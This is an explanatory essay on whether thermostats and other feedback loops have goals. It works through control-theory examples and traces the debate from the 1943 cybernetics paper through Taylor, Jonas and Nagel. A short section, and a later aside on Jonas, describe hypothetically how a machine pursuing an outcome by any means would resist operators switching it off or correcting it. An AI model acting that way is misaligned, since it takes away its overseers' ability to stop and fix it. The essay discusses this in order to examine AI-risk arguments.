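# Whether negative-feedback control loops count as goal-directed agents

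## How a control loop works, and what is being asked about it

A negative-feedback control loop holds a quantity near a chosen value by measuring the quantity and counteracting any departure. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a house, cruise control for the speed of a car, and the pancreas for blood glucose. Industry depends on such loops, and Åström and Hägglund (2019) make an educated guess that engineers install billions of them each year.

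Philosophers, control theorists and AI researchers have disagreed about whether such a device has a goal since 1943, when the founders of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines) defined purpose in terms of negative feedback. The question matters mainly because some arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous start from the premise that AI systems will have goals. A thermostat is a simple case for examining what that premise means.

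### The heated room

Take a room with an electric heater and a thermometer. Write T for the temperature of the room in °C, T_out for the temperature outdoors, and u for the heating, in degrees per hour. The temperature changes at the rate

dT/dt = −0.1(T − T_out) + u

The first term is the leak through the walls: with the heater off, a room ten degrees warmer than the street cools at one degree per hour. Now let the heating depend on the thermometer:

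u = 0.9(20 − T)

Those two lines contain all the parts of a control loop. The thermometer is the sensor. The number 20 is the set point, the temperature at which the loop is meant to keep the room, and 20 − T is the error. The heater is the actuator, which changes the temperature. The number 0.9 is the gain, which determines how much heating each degree of error produces. Engineers call T the controlled variable and the weather a disturbance, meaning an outside influence that would move the controlled variable if the loop did not oppose it. The feedback is negative because it counteracts changes in T, so when T falls, u rises. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound system howls.

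The heater warms the air, the air warms the thermometer, and the thermometer reading turns the heater down. "The Engineering of Purpose", in *The Things We Do*, describes a similar loop in a toilet cistern, where an open valve lets in water, which lifts a float, which closes the valve. This circle of cause and effect led people to use words like "purpose" for such systems.

The room settles where the leak and the heating balance. With 5 °C outside, that means 0.1(T − 5) = 0.9(20 − T), which gives T = 18.5 °C and a heating rate of 1.35. Let the weather turn to −5 °C and the balance moves to 17.5 °C, with the heating up to 2.25. The street has become ten degrees colder and the room one degree colder. Nor does the starting temperature matter much. Putting the two equations together gives dT/dt = 18 + 0.1T_out − T, so the gap between the room and its settling point shrinks by about 63% every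 hour, whether the room began at 5 °C or at 15 °C. (A heater cannot cool, so above 20 °C the rule should really read u = 0.)

A heater with its output fixed at u = 1.35 also keeps the room at 18.5 °C on the mild day, but in the same cold spell the room cools to 8.5 °C over a day or two. This is open-loop control, because nothing about the room affects the heater's output. In closed-loop control, the controller uses the measurement to adjust its action. An observer who visited only on the mild day could not tell the two heaters apart from the thermometer or the electricity meter, and would have to open a window or wait for the weather to change.

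How much feedback helps depends on the gain. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of a standard engineering textbook, gives the example of a car that slows by 5 mph on a 1% slope if the throttle stays fixed. At the gain used in the example, feedback from the speedometer divides the effect of the slope by 101. In the heated room, the factor is 10.

The heating could also be controlled without a loop, by measuring the weather. A thermometer on the outside wall could set the heating to u = 0.1(20 − T_out), which cancels the leak exactly and keeps the room at 20 °C in any weather. Engineers call this feedforward, and Bechhoefer (2005), in *Feedback for physicists*, gives the outdoor thermometer as an example. It works as long as the designer has the right value for the leak coefficient, here 0.1. If somebody leaves a window ajar and the leak doubles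 to 0.2, then with 5 °C outside, the feedforward heater still supplies 1.5 degrees per hour and the room falls to 12.5 °C. The feedback heater, without measuring the window, lets it fall only to about 17.3 °C. Bechhoefer recommends feedback because it copes with disturbances that nobody has listed in advance. However, it acts late, since there has to be an error before the loop responds, as Åström and Murray (2006) point out in *Feedback Systems*.

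The heater's maximum output also limits how much disturbance the loop can resist. If the heater can give at most 2 degrees per hour, it cannot supply the 2.25 needed during the cold spell, and the room settles at 15 °C with the heater at full power.

### The error that remains, and how engineers remove it

Under this rule the room never reaches 20 °C, because at that temperature the error, and therefore the heating, would be zero and the room would cool. Some error has to remain to keep the heater running. Bechhoefer calls this "proportional droop" because it comes from making the heating proportional to the error. The shortfall equals the heating the room needs divided by the gain, which on the mild day is 1.35/0.9 = 1.5 degrees.

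One remedy is to turn up the gain. With a gain of 9.9 instead of 0.9, the room settles at 19.85 °C on the mild day and 19.75 °C in the cold spell. But heat takes time to travel from the heater to the thermometer, and a strong response to an out-of-date reading overshoots. With a delay of half an hour, any gain above about 3.2 makes the room's temperature swing in growing waves until the heater is alternating between full power and off. Negative feedback can therefore destabilize a system that would be stable without it. Bechhoefer derives the general rule that the longer the delay, the lower the gain at which a loop becomes unstable.

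Integral action is the better remedy. The controller keeps a running total of the error over time and adds heating in proportion to it, for example u = 0.9(20 − T) + 0.2 × (total error so far). While the room is even slightly below 20 °C, the total grows and the heating grows with it, until the error is zero. The room now settles at 20 °C in both kinds of weather, with the running total supplying all 1.5 degrees per hour on the mild day and 2.5 in the cold spell. Åström and Murray (2020), in the second edition of *Feedback Systems*, give a short proof that the error must settle at zero, which also holds for much more complicated systems than a room. Suppose the heating and the error both settle to constant values. If the constant error were not zero, the running total would grow without limit and so would the heating, contradicting the assumption that it settles. The proof requires the system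 to settle, and too much integral action can prevent that.

| Heating rule | Room at 5 °C outside | Room at −5 °C outside |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, u = 1.35 | 18.5 °C | 8.5 °C |
| Feedback, gain 0.9 | 18.5 °C | 17.5 °C |
| Feedback, gain 9.9, no delay | 19.85 °C | 19.75 °C |
| Feedback, gain 0.9, with integral action | 20 °C | 20 °C |

The ordinary household thermostat is cruder than any of these because it can only switch the heater on or off. If the heater adds 3 degrees per hour, switching on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C, then on the mild day it runs for about forty minutes, stays off for about forty, and repeats. In the cold spell it runs for two hours and stays off for twenty-four minutes. The temperature never settles, but it stays close to the set point. Åström and Murray's 2006 draft adds that a good thermostat switches the heater off a little before the room reaches the set point,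 to allow for heat already on its way. Many industrial controllers have a comparable feature, a "derivative" term that makes a very modest prediction. It responds to what the error will soon be if the error keeps changing at its present rate.

Engineers encountered the leftover error and the oscillation in steam engines long before anyone had a general theory. Around 1788, James Watt fitted his engines with a governor, two weighted balls on a spinning shaft that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and so narrow the steam valve. When a load slows the engine, the balls drop and the valve opens. The valve stays open only if the balls stay lower than before, so the engine keeps running a little slower than before, the same kind of leftover error as the heated room's missing degree and a half.

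Maxwell's *On Governors* (1868) gave the equations. For a regulator of Watt's type, the final speed differs from the normal speed by the surplus of driving power over resistance, divided by the strength of the regulator. This is the same fraction as in the room example. Maxwell reserved the word "governor" for machines that bring the speed back exactly, and called the others "moderators". Watt's governor did not meet that standard, as the Clerk Maxwell Foundation notes. Maxwell also reported that when the engineer Fleeming Jenkin adjusted a true governor to act faster and faster, it broke into "a dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked too.

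### Three senses of "goal"

Someone who asks whether the heated room has a goal may be asking any of three things.

**Does the loop reliably bring about an outcome?** If so, it has a goal in the behavioural sense, meaning an outcome that a system reaches or keeps from many starting points and despite disturbances. This is mostly a matter for measurement, but somebody first has to specify the outcome, the starting points and the disturbances. If the dial reads 20 and the room stays at 18.5, the outcome could be the number on the dial, the temperature the room actually keeps, or the sensor's reading. In an example from Pearson, new ovens were installed against the wall behind a house's thermostat. Whenever dinner is in the oven on a cold day, the thermostat registers warmth and the furnace stays off, so one of the authors freezes in his study even though the loop is holding its sensor reading.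 A definition broad enough to include every loop may also include too much, since an unheated room ends up at the temperature of the street, whatever temperature it started at.

**Is it useful to describe the loop as wanting that outcome?** In the interpretive sense, a goal is an outcome we ascribe to a system because doing so helps to predict or explain its behaviour. Someone who has the two equations can forecast the room's temperature to a tenth of a degree without the word "want", but a visitor who has never seen them can still predict that the heater will come on when the window opens by thinking of the thermostat as wanting 20 °C. Whether that description adds anything for people who already have the equations is a question about explanation, which temperature measurements can't settle. *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, a university textbook, describes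 the thermostat as an agent with preferences "embedded" in it, such as keeping people comfortable, though the thermostat arguably does not know that it has them. The textbook treats purposiveness as a modelling assumption that may suit one application and not another, and that may be unnecessary for some purposes even when modelling a dog. On that view, calling something a goal reflects a choice by the person describing the system. The textbook also notes that an agent's preferences are often those of its designer.

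**Would the loop take any means to the outcome, including protecting its own operation?** A system has a goal in the instrumental sense if it will use any available means to reach an outcome, including keeping itself running. Pearson's chapter tells a joke about manual control that shows the difference between a means somebody intended and one that merely works. A new employee at a nitroglycerin factory had orders to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the man holding the thermometer under the cold tap. He was keeping the reading down, as ordered, but in a way his employer had not thought to rule out. In the heated room, the equivalent would be for the loop to shut the window, take a heater from next door, or stop someone from pulling the plug.

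The instrumental question is the one that matters for AI risk. Operators can tolerate a machine that persistently maintains an outcome if they know the channel through which it acts and can switch it off when the outcome turns out to be wrong. Many badly tuned controllers have done harm, and the usual remedy is to stop the machine and adjust it. That remedy fails if the machine pursues its outcome by any means available. Being switched off would prevent the outcome, so the machine would treat an operator's attempt to correct it as another disturbance to overcome, and a more capable machine would have more ways to do so. Arguments that AI systems would resist being switched off depend on those systems having goals in this sense. Showing that a system reliably reaches some outcome, or that people find it convenient to speak of what it wants, does not by itself show that it has such goals.

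## 1943 to 1953: purpose defined as negative feedback, and the first objections

The idea that negative feedback amounts to purpose came out of wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. A shell cannot change course once fired, so a gunner has to aim where the plane will be when the shell arrives. If the plane flies at 100 metres per second and the shell takes twenty seconds, the gunner has to aim two kilometres ahead of the plane, and the pilot has twenty seconds to turn. In the early 1940s Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on a device meant to characterise a pilot's zigzags, anticipate the plane's position and launch a shell to meet it, as Galison (1994) describes in *The Ontology of the Enemy*.

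The project failed, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it got Wiener thinking about systems that act to shrink the gap between the current state and an intended one, in this case between a plane and the exploding shells. Engineers had used negative feedback since the steam-engine governor. Wiener and his colleagues added the claim that the same analysis covers animals and people, which Pickering links to the thinking of Wiener's friend Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist. Rosenblueth had been the chief collaborator of Walter Cannon, who coined the term homeostasis for the way a body keeps quantities such as its temperature steady. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early account of the field, reports that Cannon had even noticed that demands on the body can alter the value it maintains, known in control terms as the set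 point.

In January 1943 the two men and the engineer Julian Bigelow published a seven-page paper that became the founding document of cybernetics.

### Four divisions of behaviour

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) study an object from outside, through its output (the changes it produces in its surroundings), its input (the outside events that modify it) and the relation between the two. They leave its internal structure to what they call functional study. They count any change of an object with respect to its surroundings as behaviour. This definition covers nearly everything, so they narrow the term by a series of divisions.

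They first divide behaviour by its source of energy. In active behaviour the object supplies the energy for its output, perhaps from a store that something else filled earlier. In passive behaviour the energy comes directly from the input, as when somebody throws a stone, or the object merely controls energy that stays outside it, as a soaring bird does with moving air. Only active behaviour can count as purposeful. This has an odd result for control loops. Watt's governor is passive on its own, because it only moves a valve while the steam does the work. It becomes active only if we count the engine and boiler as part of the same object. The same is true of a thermostat on a wall, and the paper gives no rule for where an object ends. Energy soon dropped out of the theory. The *Recapitulation* treats it as immaterial and describes information as what travels round the circuit.

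"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) classifies active behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and otherwise as random. It defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. This definition fits a torpedo, which ends its run by hitting a ship, better than a thermostat, whose operation has no end point. The paper mentions neither thermostats nor governors. To cover them, "final condition" has to include a condition that a system maintains continuously.

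Rosenblueth and colleagues argue that not every machine is purposeful, even though people build machines for a reason. The makers of a roulette wheel design it to have no purpose. A clockmaker has a purpose and the clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed toward a specific final condition. Someone can fire a gun for a definite purpose or at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how the gun works. By contrast, they call machines such as a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful", and engineers coined the word "servomechanism" for such machines.

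The paper then divides purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal modify it along the way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement, so the strike is purposeful but has no feedback. Yet the paper also claims that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, which seems to rule the snake out. Its explanation is that some signals from the goal are necessary at some time, and the snake did see the frog before striking. An engineer would call this feedforward, like the outdoor thermometer that sets the heating in advance without checking the result. The paper's other example, a machine that somebody has set to hit a luminous object although the machine is insensitive to light, is harder to reconcile with the claim. No signal from the goal reaches the machine except through the person who aimed it, so it is difficult to see how it differs from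 a gun.

The last division is by prediction. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to without predicting its path. A cat runs toward where the mouse is going to be, which the authors call first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both target and stone, and shooting with a bow or sling takes a higher order still. The senses limit prediction. A bloodhound can only trail, because scent carries information about place but not time. The nervous system also limits it, and the authors guess that a rat or a dog could not manage the third or fourth order, while a human being perhaps could. A thermostat that switches the heater off early, to allow for heat already on its way, is near the bottom of this scale, with the cat. The scale therefore puts people and simple machines in one series. It measures how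 well a system reaches its goal but not how many different means the system could use, so a torpedo that predicts very well could rank high even though it can steer only with its rudder.

### Tremor as a fault in a loop

The paper's most striking evidence that bodies work like servomechanisms comes from patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. At rest they have no obvious motor trouble. But when one tries to carry a glass of water from the table to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, until the water spills. A machine steering toward a moving light can fail in a similar way. If it overshoots badly, the light is now on its other side and the signal is stronger, so the machine swings back harder and overshoots further, until it misses altogether. A high gain and a delay produce the same growing oscillation in a heated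 room.

Rosenblueth and colleagues infer that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. An analogy between two wobbles does not establish this by itself, but it supports the idea that reaching for something involves continuous correction, because a movement fixed in advance would have no loop to go unstable. The analogy does not bear on whether a loop that is not part of a person has a purpose. *The Things We Do* notes that in the index of Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics*, the word "purpose" appears only in "purpose tremor", the name of this condition.

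### An observer's interpretation or a fact about the machine

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" ends up restricting the word "teleological", the traditional term for anything involving purposes or ends, to behaviour controlled by negative feedback. According to the paper, teleology had fallen into disrepute because philosophers took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one. In a feedback loop, no later event does this. The heater responds to the present error in the room's temperature, which can exist whether or not the room ever reaches 20 °C. This removed a real obstacle to talking about purpose in science, and none of the critics below disputes it.

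The definition of purpose is a problem because it depends partly on observers and partly on machines. Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, so presumably the same behaviour might be purposeful to one observer and not to another. Yet they treated the torpedo as intrinsically purposeful, whoever is watching. They saw that "may be interpreted" was weak and conceded that the definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". They kept the concept because they thought purpose in voluntary action was a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. They argued that when we decide to drink, we select the act of drinking and the muscle movements follow. An experimenter who stimulates the motor cortex produces a movement without triggering a purpose.

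That is a claim about what happens inside the nervous system, but the authors had promised to study objects from outside. The word "intrinsically" raises the same difficulty. An observer can interpret a well-aimed gun as directed at a plane. The gun lacks intrinsic purpose because no signal runs from the plane to the gun's aim, which is a fact about how the gun works. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces a related ambiguity, between a thing's own purpose and one that somebody gives it, to earlier behaviourist psychology.

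An outside observer can tell a feedback heater from one with constant output by opening a window, which changes only the input. Interfering in this way can show from behaviour that a loop is correcting an error, but it does not supply a description of the goal. In the 1943 definition, error is the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so an observer must still interpret some state as the purpose.

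### Taylor's objections

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, criticised this gap in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). By then the 1943 paper had gained a wider readership because Wiener's *Cybernetics*, published two years earlier, was attracting attention well outside the sciences. Taylor began with the paper's definitions. He noted that if behaviour is any change with respect to surroundings, then even a static object behaves whenever the things around it move.

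His more serious complaint was that everything that changes ends in some condition or other, so that an observer can take whatever happens to come about and call it the goal. The heated room shows how much force this has. Switch the heater off and the temperature obeys

dT/dt = 0.1(T_out − T)

which is exactly the equation of a proportional control loop with a set point of T_out and a gain of 0.1. The room's temperature changes in proportion to its "error", and if a party warms the room it goes back to street temperature when the guests leave. Even the division by energy fails to exclude it, because a warm room heats the street from its own store and so behaves actively.

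The two rooms still differ in mechanism. In the heated one, a thermometer sends an error signal along a wire to a separate device that acts on it. Cutting the wire stops the correction, though the heater still works. The cooling room has no such wire, and its heat just leaks out. Taylor's objection therefore succeeds against "final condition" as a definition of a goal, and against any definition based only on the form of the equation, but not against one that requires a sensor, a comparison and an actuator. However, a definition with those requirements describes the mechanism, which the behaviouristic method was supposed to leave out.

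Another difficulty is that people look for things that do not exist. A prospector may drill for months where there is no oil. His drilling is as purposeful as anybody's, but no signal from the oil can guide it, and there is no final condition in which he and the oil stand in a definite relation. A definition based on the torpedo, which follows the noise of a real target, therefore does not cover him. A control loop can still be directed at a state that never comes about. A thermostat's set point is a standard inside the loop, so it can drive the heater toward 20 °C through a cold spell in which the heater is too weak to get the room above 15 °C. But the missing state has to be a value of something that the loop's sensor measures, and the prospector has no sensor that measures oil and compares the reading with a desired amount.

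Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify an inanimate object's goal without assuming a human purpose. For example, a torpedo that steers by sound might turn until two microphones in its nose receive equal signals. Its goal could be to sink a ship, reach the loudest sound, equalize its microphone signals or explode. All four descriptions fit a successful run. We say its goal is to sink the ship because that is what the navy wants, and for the same reason we say it missed if it follows a noisy decoy.

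Control theorists do have an objective answer. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, blamed cybernetics' disappointing record in psychology partly on a failure to describe control from the behaving system's own point of view. For Powers, a control system is organised around its inputs, so its goal should be sought in the quantity it senses. For the torpedo, that is the balance of its microphones, which one can check by playing a noise to one side. But this goal doesn't include hitting the ship, so it is narrower and duller than the one that made people call the torpedo purposeful. Similarly, a thermostat next to a hot oven holds its sensor at 20 °C while the study freezes.

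### The car and its driver

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied with some irritation in the same journal, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They felt that Taylor had emphatically objected to practically everything in their earlier paper. Their central example was a car pursuing a man. The car turns after him wherever he runs, and he will conclude that it is trying to hit him before he can see who is driving. If he then discovers that the steering is automatic, the pursuit is the same as before. Anyone who stops calling it purposeful at that point needs to give a reason, since the pursuit was the evidence of purpose.

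This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that machines lack purposes by definition. But it proves less than it seems to, because learning how something works sometimes does make us stop calling it purposeful. A trailer follows the car ahead round every bend, but nobody who has noticed the tow bar thinks the trailer is pursuing the car. The automatic car differs because it detects the man's position and corrects its course. The example therefore supports the part of the 1943 theory about error-correcting mechanisms, but not the part about what observers may interpret as purposeful. Taylor could also accept the whole example and say that the purpose belongs to whoever built the steering.

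Rosenblueth and Wiener had complained, fairly, that Taylor criticised their account of purpose without offering one. His rejoinder, in the same issue, defined behaviour as purposeful when the agent desires some future outcome, believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about, and behaves that way partly because of that desire and belief. He acknowledged a debt to Ducasse's 1926 essay, *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*. He also pointed out that more than thirty years earlier, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry had reviewed a thesis practically identical to Rosenblueth and Wiener's, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. Perry himself preferred to define purpose by the agent's expectations.

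Taylor's definition handles the case of the prospector, who can desire oil and believe that it is under his feet whether or not it is there. It also fits the fact that people usually know what they are doing without watching themselves, but can find out what a torpedo is doing only by watching it or taking it apart. Moulyn (1951), in a response also called *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, thought the exchange had overlooked this psychological side of the problem.

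Taylor's definition does not settle whether a thermostat has a purpose, because the answer depends on what counts as a belief or a desire. Taylor used both words broadly. He wrote that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. But if a belief need not involve any thinking, it is harder to explain why a thermostat whose sensor reads 17 °C does not believe that the room is cold, or why its set point of 20 °C is not a desire. If beliefs require consciousness, the definition excludes thermostats, but only by relying on a theory of mind that Taylor would have to defend separately. He had moved the disagreement from the word "purpose" to the words "belief" and "desire", and philosophers took it up again in those terms in the 1970s.

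### Jonas: serving a purpose and having one

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about the nature of living things, raised a different objection to the theory in 1953. He accepted engineers' use of feedback and signals, but disputed the philosophical claim that these ideas explain animal behaviour and thought in exactly the same sense as they explain machines. According to Sachs (2023) in *Naturalized Teleology*, Jonas thought that cybernetics had failed to give a scientific account of purpose, and that the reality of purpose rests on our experience of being alive.

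In one argument, Jonas disputed the claim by Rosenblueth and colleagues that a clock's movement strives toward no final condition. He replied that it plainly has one, since a wound clock runs down and stops. But "end" can mean either a stopping place or an aim, and the clock has only a stopping place. Like Taylor's similar complaint, this argument weakens the definition of a goal as a final condition. It does not weaken the feedback definition, because nothing in the clock measures how far the spring has left to unwind and adjusts the movement accordingly.

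His best-known argument is about a torpedo with a human pilot. While she steers, the purpose is hers, and the torpedo is her instrument. If she is replaced by a regulator that connects the sensors to the rudder, the regulator has no purpose of its own, because it is just another mechanical part. The torpedo as a whole remains an instrument of whoever launched it, and it makes no sense to suppose that it acquires a purpose when the pilot leaves. He concluded that the cyberneticists had confused serving a purpose with having one.

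The distinction between serving a purpose and having one is useful, and most people would draw it in the same place. A corkscrew, for example, serves a purpose but doesn't have one. As an argument against cybernetics, though, the case of the pilot comes close to assuming its conclusion. Wiener and his colleagues held that having a purpose, at least in steering, consists in correcting error by feedback. On that theory, anything that takes over the pilot's steering also takes over that part of her purpose, so they deny the premise that the regulator has none. Jonas also can't support the premise by pointing out that the regulator is only a part, because the pilot has a plan to sink a ship even though no single nerve cell in her does.

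The fact that a torpedo serves its owner's purposes also does not show that it has none of its own. A conscripted pilot can serve the navy's purposes and still have others, and a sheepdog can serve the shepherd while wanting to chase the sheep.

The thought experiment does show one real difference between the pilot and the regulator. If the pilot hears by radio that the war is over, she will turn away, because hitting the ship was only a means to something else she cared about. The regulator will carry on toward the ship, because hitting it is all the regulator steers by. This difference in behaviour shows up only outside the conditions of an ordinary run, and someone in Wiener's position could reply that the pilot contains more loops and longer predictions. Some later philosophers took this approach and looked for purpose in persistence and in variety of means.

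### Need as the source of goals

Jonas had an independent reason for saying that the regulator has no purpose. He held that an organism acts because of what it needs. It keeps itself distinct from its surroundings only by continually taking matter and energy from them, and it dies if it stops. Jonas called this combination of independence and dependence "needful freedom". Things can therefore go well or badly for an organism, which gives it something to pursue. A thermostat is no worse off if the heater breaks and the room stays at 5 °C for years, although anyone living there would be. As Sachs reconstructs the argument, feedback may be necessary for purpose in living things, but it is not sufficient.

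If this is right, the regulator lacks a purpose because it has no needs, and the pilot adds nothing to the argument. The claim about needs then has to stand on its own. It gives a reason for the ordinary feeling that a goal must belong to somebody, and it also identifies an omission in the 1943 paper. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" lists deep structural differences between organisms and machines, covering colloids and metals, ions and electrons, and the speed of nerves and circuits, but it leaves out the fact that an organism has to keep itself in existence.

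Yet a living thing's goals can conflict with its needs. People starve themselves for a political cause, and a bee stings and dies. Jonas could answer that only a being with needs can care about anything, even things that are bad for it. But this replaces the claim that needs explain goals with the weaker claim that goals occur only in things with needs, which requires more evidence. A robot that looks for a charging point whenever its battery runs low raises a second problem. Like a living thing, it stops unless it keeps drawing energy from its surroundings, yet an ordinary control loop with battery charge as the controlled variable produces its behaviour. Either the robot has a need, in which case feedback and a battery are enough to create one, or a need is something more than depending on one's own activity to keep going.

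The claim also has little to do with instrumental goals. For Jonas, goals come from the need to stay in existence. In arguments about AI risk, staying in existence is only a means to other goals, so a machine that needs nothing might still resist being switched off. Jonas would say that such a machine serves a purpose but has none of its own, though its operators would find it just as hard to stop.

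Jonas ultimately based his case on our own experience of being alive. A perfect mathematical physicist without a body, he argued, would see only particles passing through temporary arrangements, and would miss the fact that some of those arrangements are individuals that act for their own sake. We know this because we are alive ourselves, or as Jonas put it, "life can only be known by life". Our experience is good evidence that at least one kind of thing has purposes, but much weaker evidence about which other things do. Jonas extended the conclusion to starfish and maple trees because of what they share with us and withheld it from torpedoes, but his dispute with the cyberneticists was about which resemblances matter.

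### What later writers on organisms kept

Since the 1990s, several groups of philosophers and biologists have returned to Jonas and kept different parts of his view. Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and their colleagues keep the idea of need but reject the idea that science cannot explain it. Their "organisational approach" describes an organism as a set of constraints, which are structures that channel a flow of energy or matter as a pipe channels water. Each constraint helps to maintain at least one other and depends on at least one other. For example, a cell's membrane keeps its enzymes together, and the enzymes make the material of the membrane. This mutual dependence, which they call closure, continues only while energy flows through the organism. Closure makes the cell partly independent of its surroundings, while its need for energy makes it dependent on them, so the approach describes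 Jonas's "needful freedom" in chemical terms.

Sachs concludes that the cyberneticists were right to explain purpose by circular causation but chose the wrong kind of circular process. In a servomechanism, information circulates through a structure that stays the same, whereas the circular process in a cell produces the cell's own structure. This criterion of self-production sorts the earlier examples fairly clearly. The heated room fails because its loop makes neither its thermometer nor its heater and cannot mend a broken wire. The charging robot fails because it maintains only its energy supply. A candle flame comes slightly closer to meeting the criterion because it melts the wax that feeds it, but it doesn't make the wick.

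It is less clear how much of itself a system has to produce. The definition requires it to produce only some of the conditions it depends on, since no animal makes its own oxygen. Sachs admits that it is not obvious why more constraints should turn a self-organising thing like a flame into one with purposes. He also admits that the approach may identify the kind of causation behind purpose without explaining how purpose arises from it. The criterion doesn't require a system to be made of carbon or to have evolved, so a machine that built and repaired its own parts could presumably satisfy it.

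Enactivists, who hold that minds grow out of the way living things maintain themselves, adopted more of Jonas's thought. Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela brought his appeal to lived experience into the programme in 2002, and Evan Thompson concluded from it that there are signs of mind wherever there is life. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward objected in 2015 that this is anthropomorphic because it projects human self-knowledge onto every organism. Sachs thinks the objection is sound against enactivism as a scientific research programme, which in his view should adopt the organisational approach instead. He leaves open whether a broader philosophy of nature could still use Jonas's method. Franzini Tibaldeo, in *The meaning of life* (2015), is more sympathetic and regards Jonas's criticism of reductionism in Wiener's cybernetics as still fundamental.

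Nahas thinks the lasting point made by Jonas and other critics of the period is that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it. He defines an agent as a system that pursues a particular way of life, and says a device has a function because it contributes to some agent's goal. On this account, the 20 °C on a thermostat's dial is the householder's goal. Decades earlier, Daniel Dennett had rejected the underlying contrast between intrinsic and derived purposes by denying that even our own purposes are intrinsic in the required sense. The pancreas and an insulin pump with a glucose sensor both regulate blood glucose by negative feedback. If goals belong to agents, the pancreas has no more of a goal than the pump does, and both serve the patient, so Nahas's account does not simply separate living loops from artificial ones.

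## 1950 to 1978: defining goal-directed behaviour by what a system does under disturbance

Taylor had shown that an observer can call almost any final condition a goal, and he proposed bringing beliefs and desires back into the definition. Between 1950 and the late 1970s, several philosophers and scientists tried to define goals without them. They looked for a pattern, common to falcons, kidneys and thermostats, in what a system does when something interferes with it. Tugby (2024) explains in *The property of goal-directedness* that the aim was to define a goal in terms that don't already mention goals or intentions. A successful definition would give the behavioural sense of "goal" an exact meaning.

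### Many circumstances, one outcome

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) started from the fit between an organism's behaviour and its circumstances, which he called "directive correlation". It involves a circumstance, a response, a later outcome, and an earlier event that influences both the circumstance and the response. These two are directively correlated if a different earlier event would have changed them both but left them matched in the way the outcome requires.

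In the heated room, the earlier event could be a change in the weather. A loop with integral action adjusts its heating to equal the heat loss in either kind of weather. The match matters because the heating that suits the mild day would leave the room at 10 °C in the cold spell. But a feedforward heater, which measures only the weather, also matches its heating to the loss, so Sommerhoff's definition doesn't require feedback. This makes it easier to cover the snake's strike, which was hard to fit into the 1943 paper's account, but it also means that directive correlation can't distinguish control loops from feedforward systems.

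The British philosopher Richard Braithwaite used a simpler idea, plasticity. Behaviour is plastic if it reaches the same outcome in different circumstances, often by different routes. Braithwaite called the set of circumstances in which it succeeds its "variancy". Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* traces the idea of plasticity to a 1947 paper.

This allows a numerical comparison, though the observer still has to choose the outcome. Suppose the outcome is a room between 17 and 20 °C. The feedback heater with a gain of 0.9 keeps the room in that range whenever the street is between −10 and 20 °C, provided the heater is powerful enough. The heater with constant output does so only when the street is between 3.5 and 6.5 °C. On this measure, goal-directedness is a matter of degree, and feedback increases it tenfold, by widening the range of tolerable street temperatures from 3 °C to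 30 °C.

### Persistence, and the marble in the bowl

Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, added persistence to plasticity. A system is persistent if it changes to compensate for disturbances that would otherwise move it away from its goal. His standard example was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. If the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles adjust how fast they release water into it.

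Nagel defended this view against two rivals in lectures in 1977. Okasha (2022) reviews both rivals in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. One ties goals to intentions, and Nagel thought it could not cover a tadpole growing into a frog. The other, from the biologist Ernst Mayr, defines a goal-directed process as one guided by an inner program. Nagel objected that a program also guides the knee reflex, which has no goal. He also argued that we can't observe the program, so we must be judging goals by behaviour. Okasha finds this second argument unconvincing because it confuses how we recognise a goal-directed process with what makes it one, just as we usually recognise gold by its colour even though the colour doesn't make it gold.

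The standard counterexample to plasticity and persistence is a marble in a bowl. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and rolls back if someone flicks it. Near the bottom, the pull toward the centre is proportional to the marble's distance x from it. If the bowl is full of honey, so that friction dominates, the marble obeys

dx/dt = −kx

where k depends on the steepness of the bowl and the thickness of the honey. This has the same form as the equation of the unheated room, and so of a proportional control loop. A steady push even holds the marble slightly off centre, like the leftover error in the heated room. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* notes a similar resemblance between the search for stability results in mechanics and biologists' arguments about persistence.

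Nagel admitted that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium is plastic and persistent, and that calling all of them goal-directed would make the term useless. He therefore added a requirement from Sommerhoff that the variables governing the system be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others. The marble is supposed to fail this requirement because its position on the slope fixes the force that pulls it back, while the thermostat is supposed to meet it. At 18 °C the loop supplies 1.8 degrees of heating per hour only because a wire connects the thermometer to the heater. If someone cuts the wire, the heater can run at any rate at that temperature. Nagel made the same point about Watt's governor, whose arms can spread to any angle at any engine speed once disconnected from the engine.

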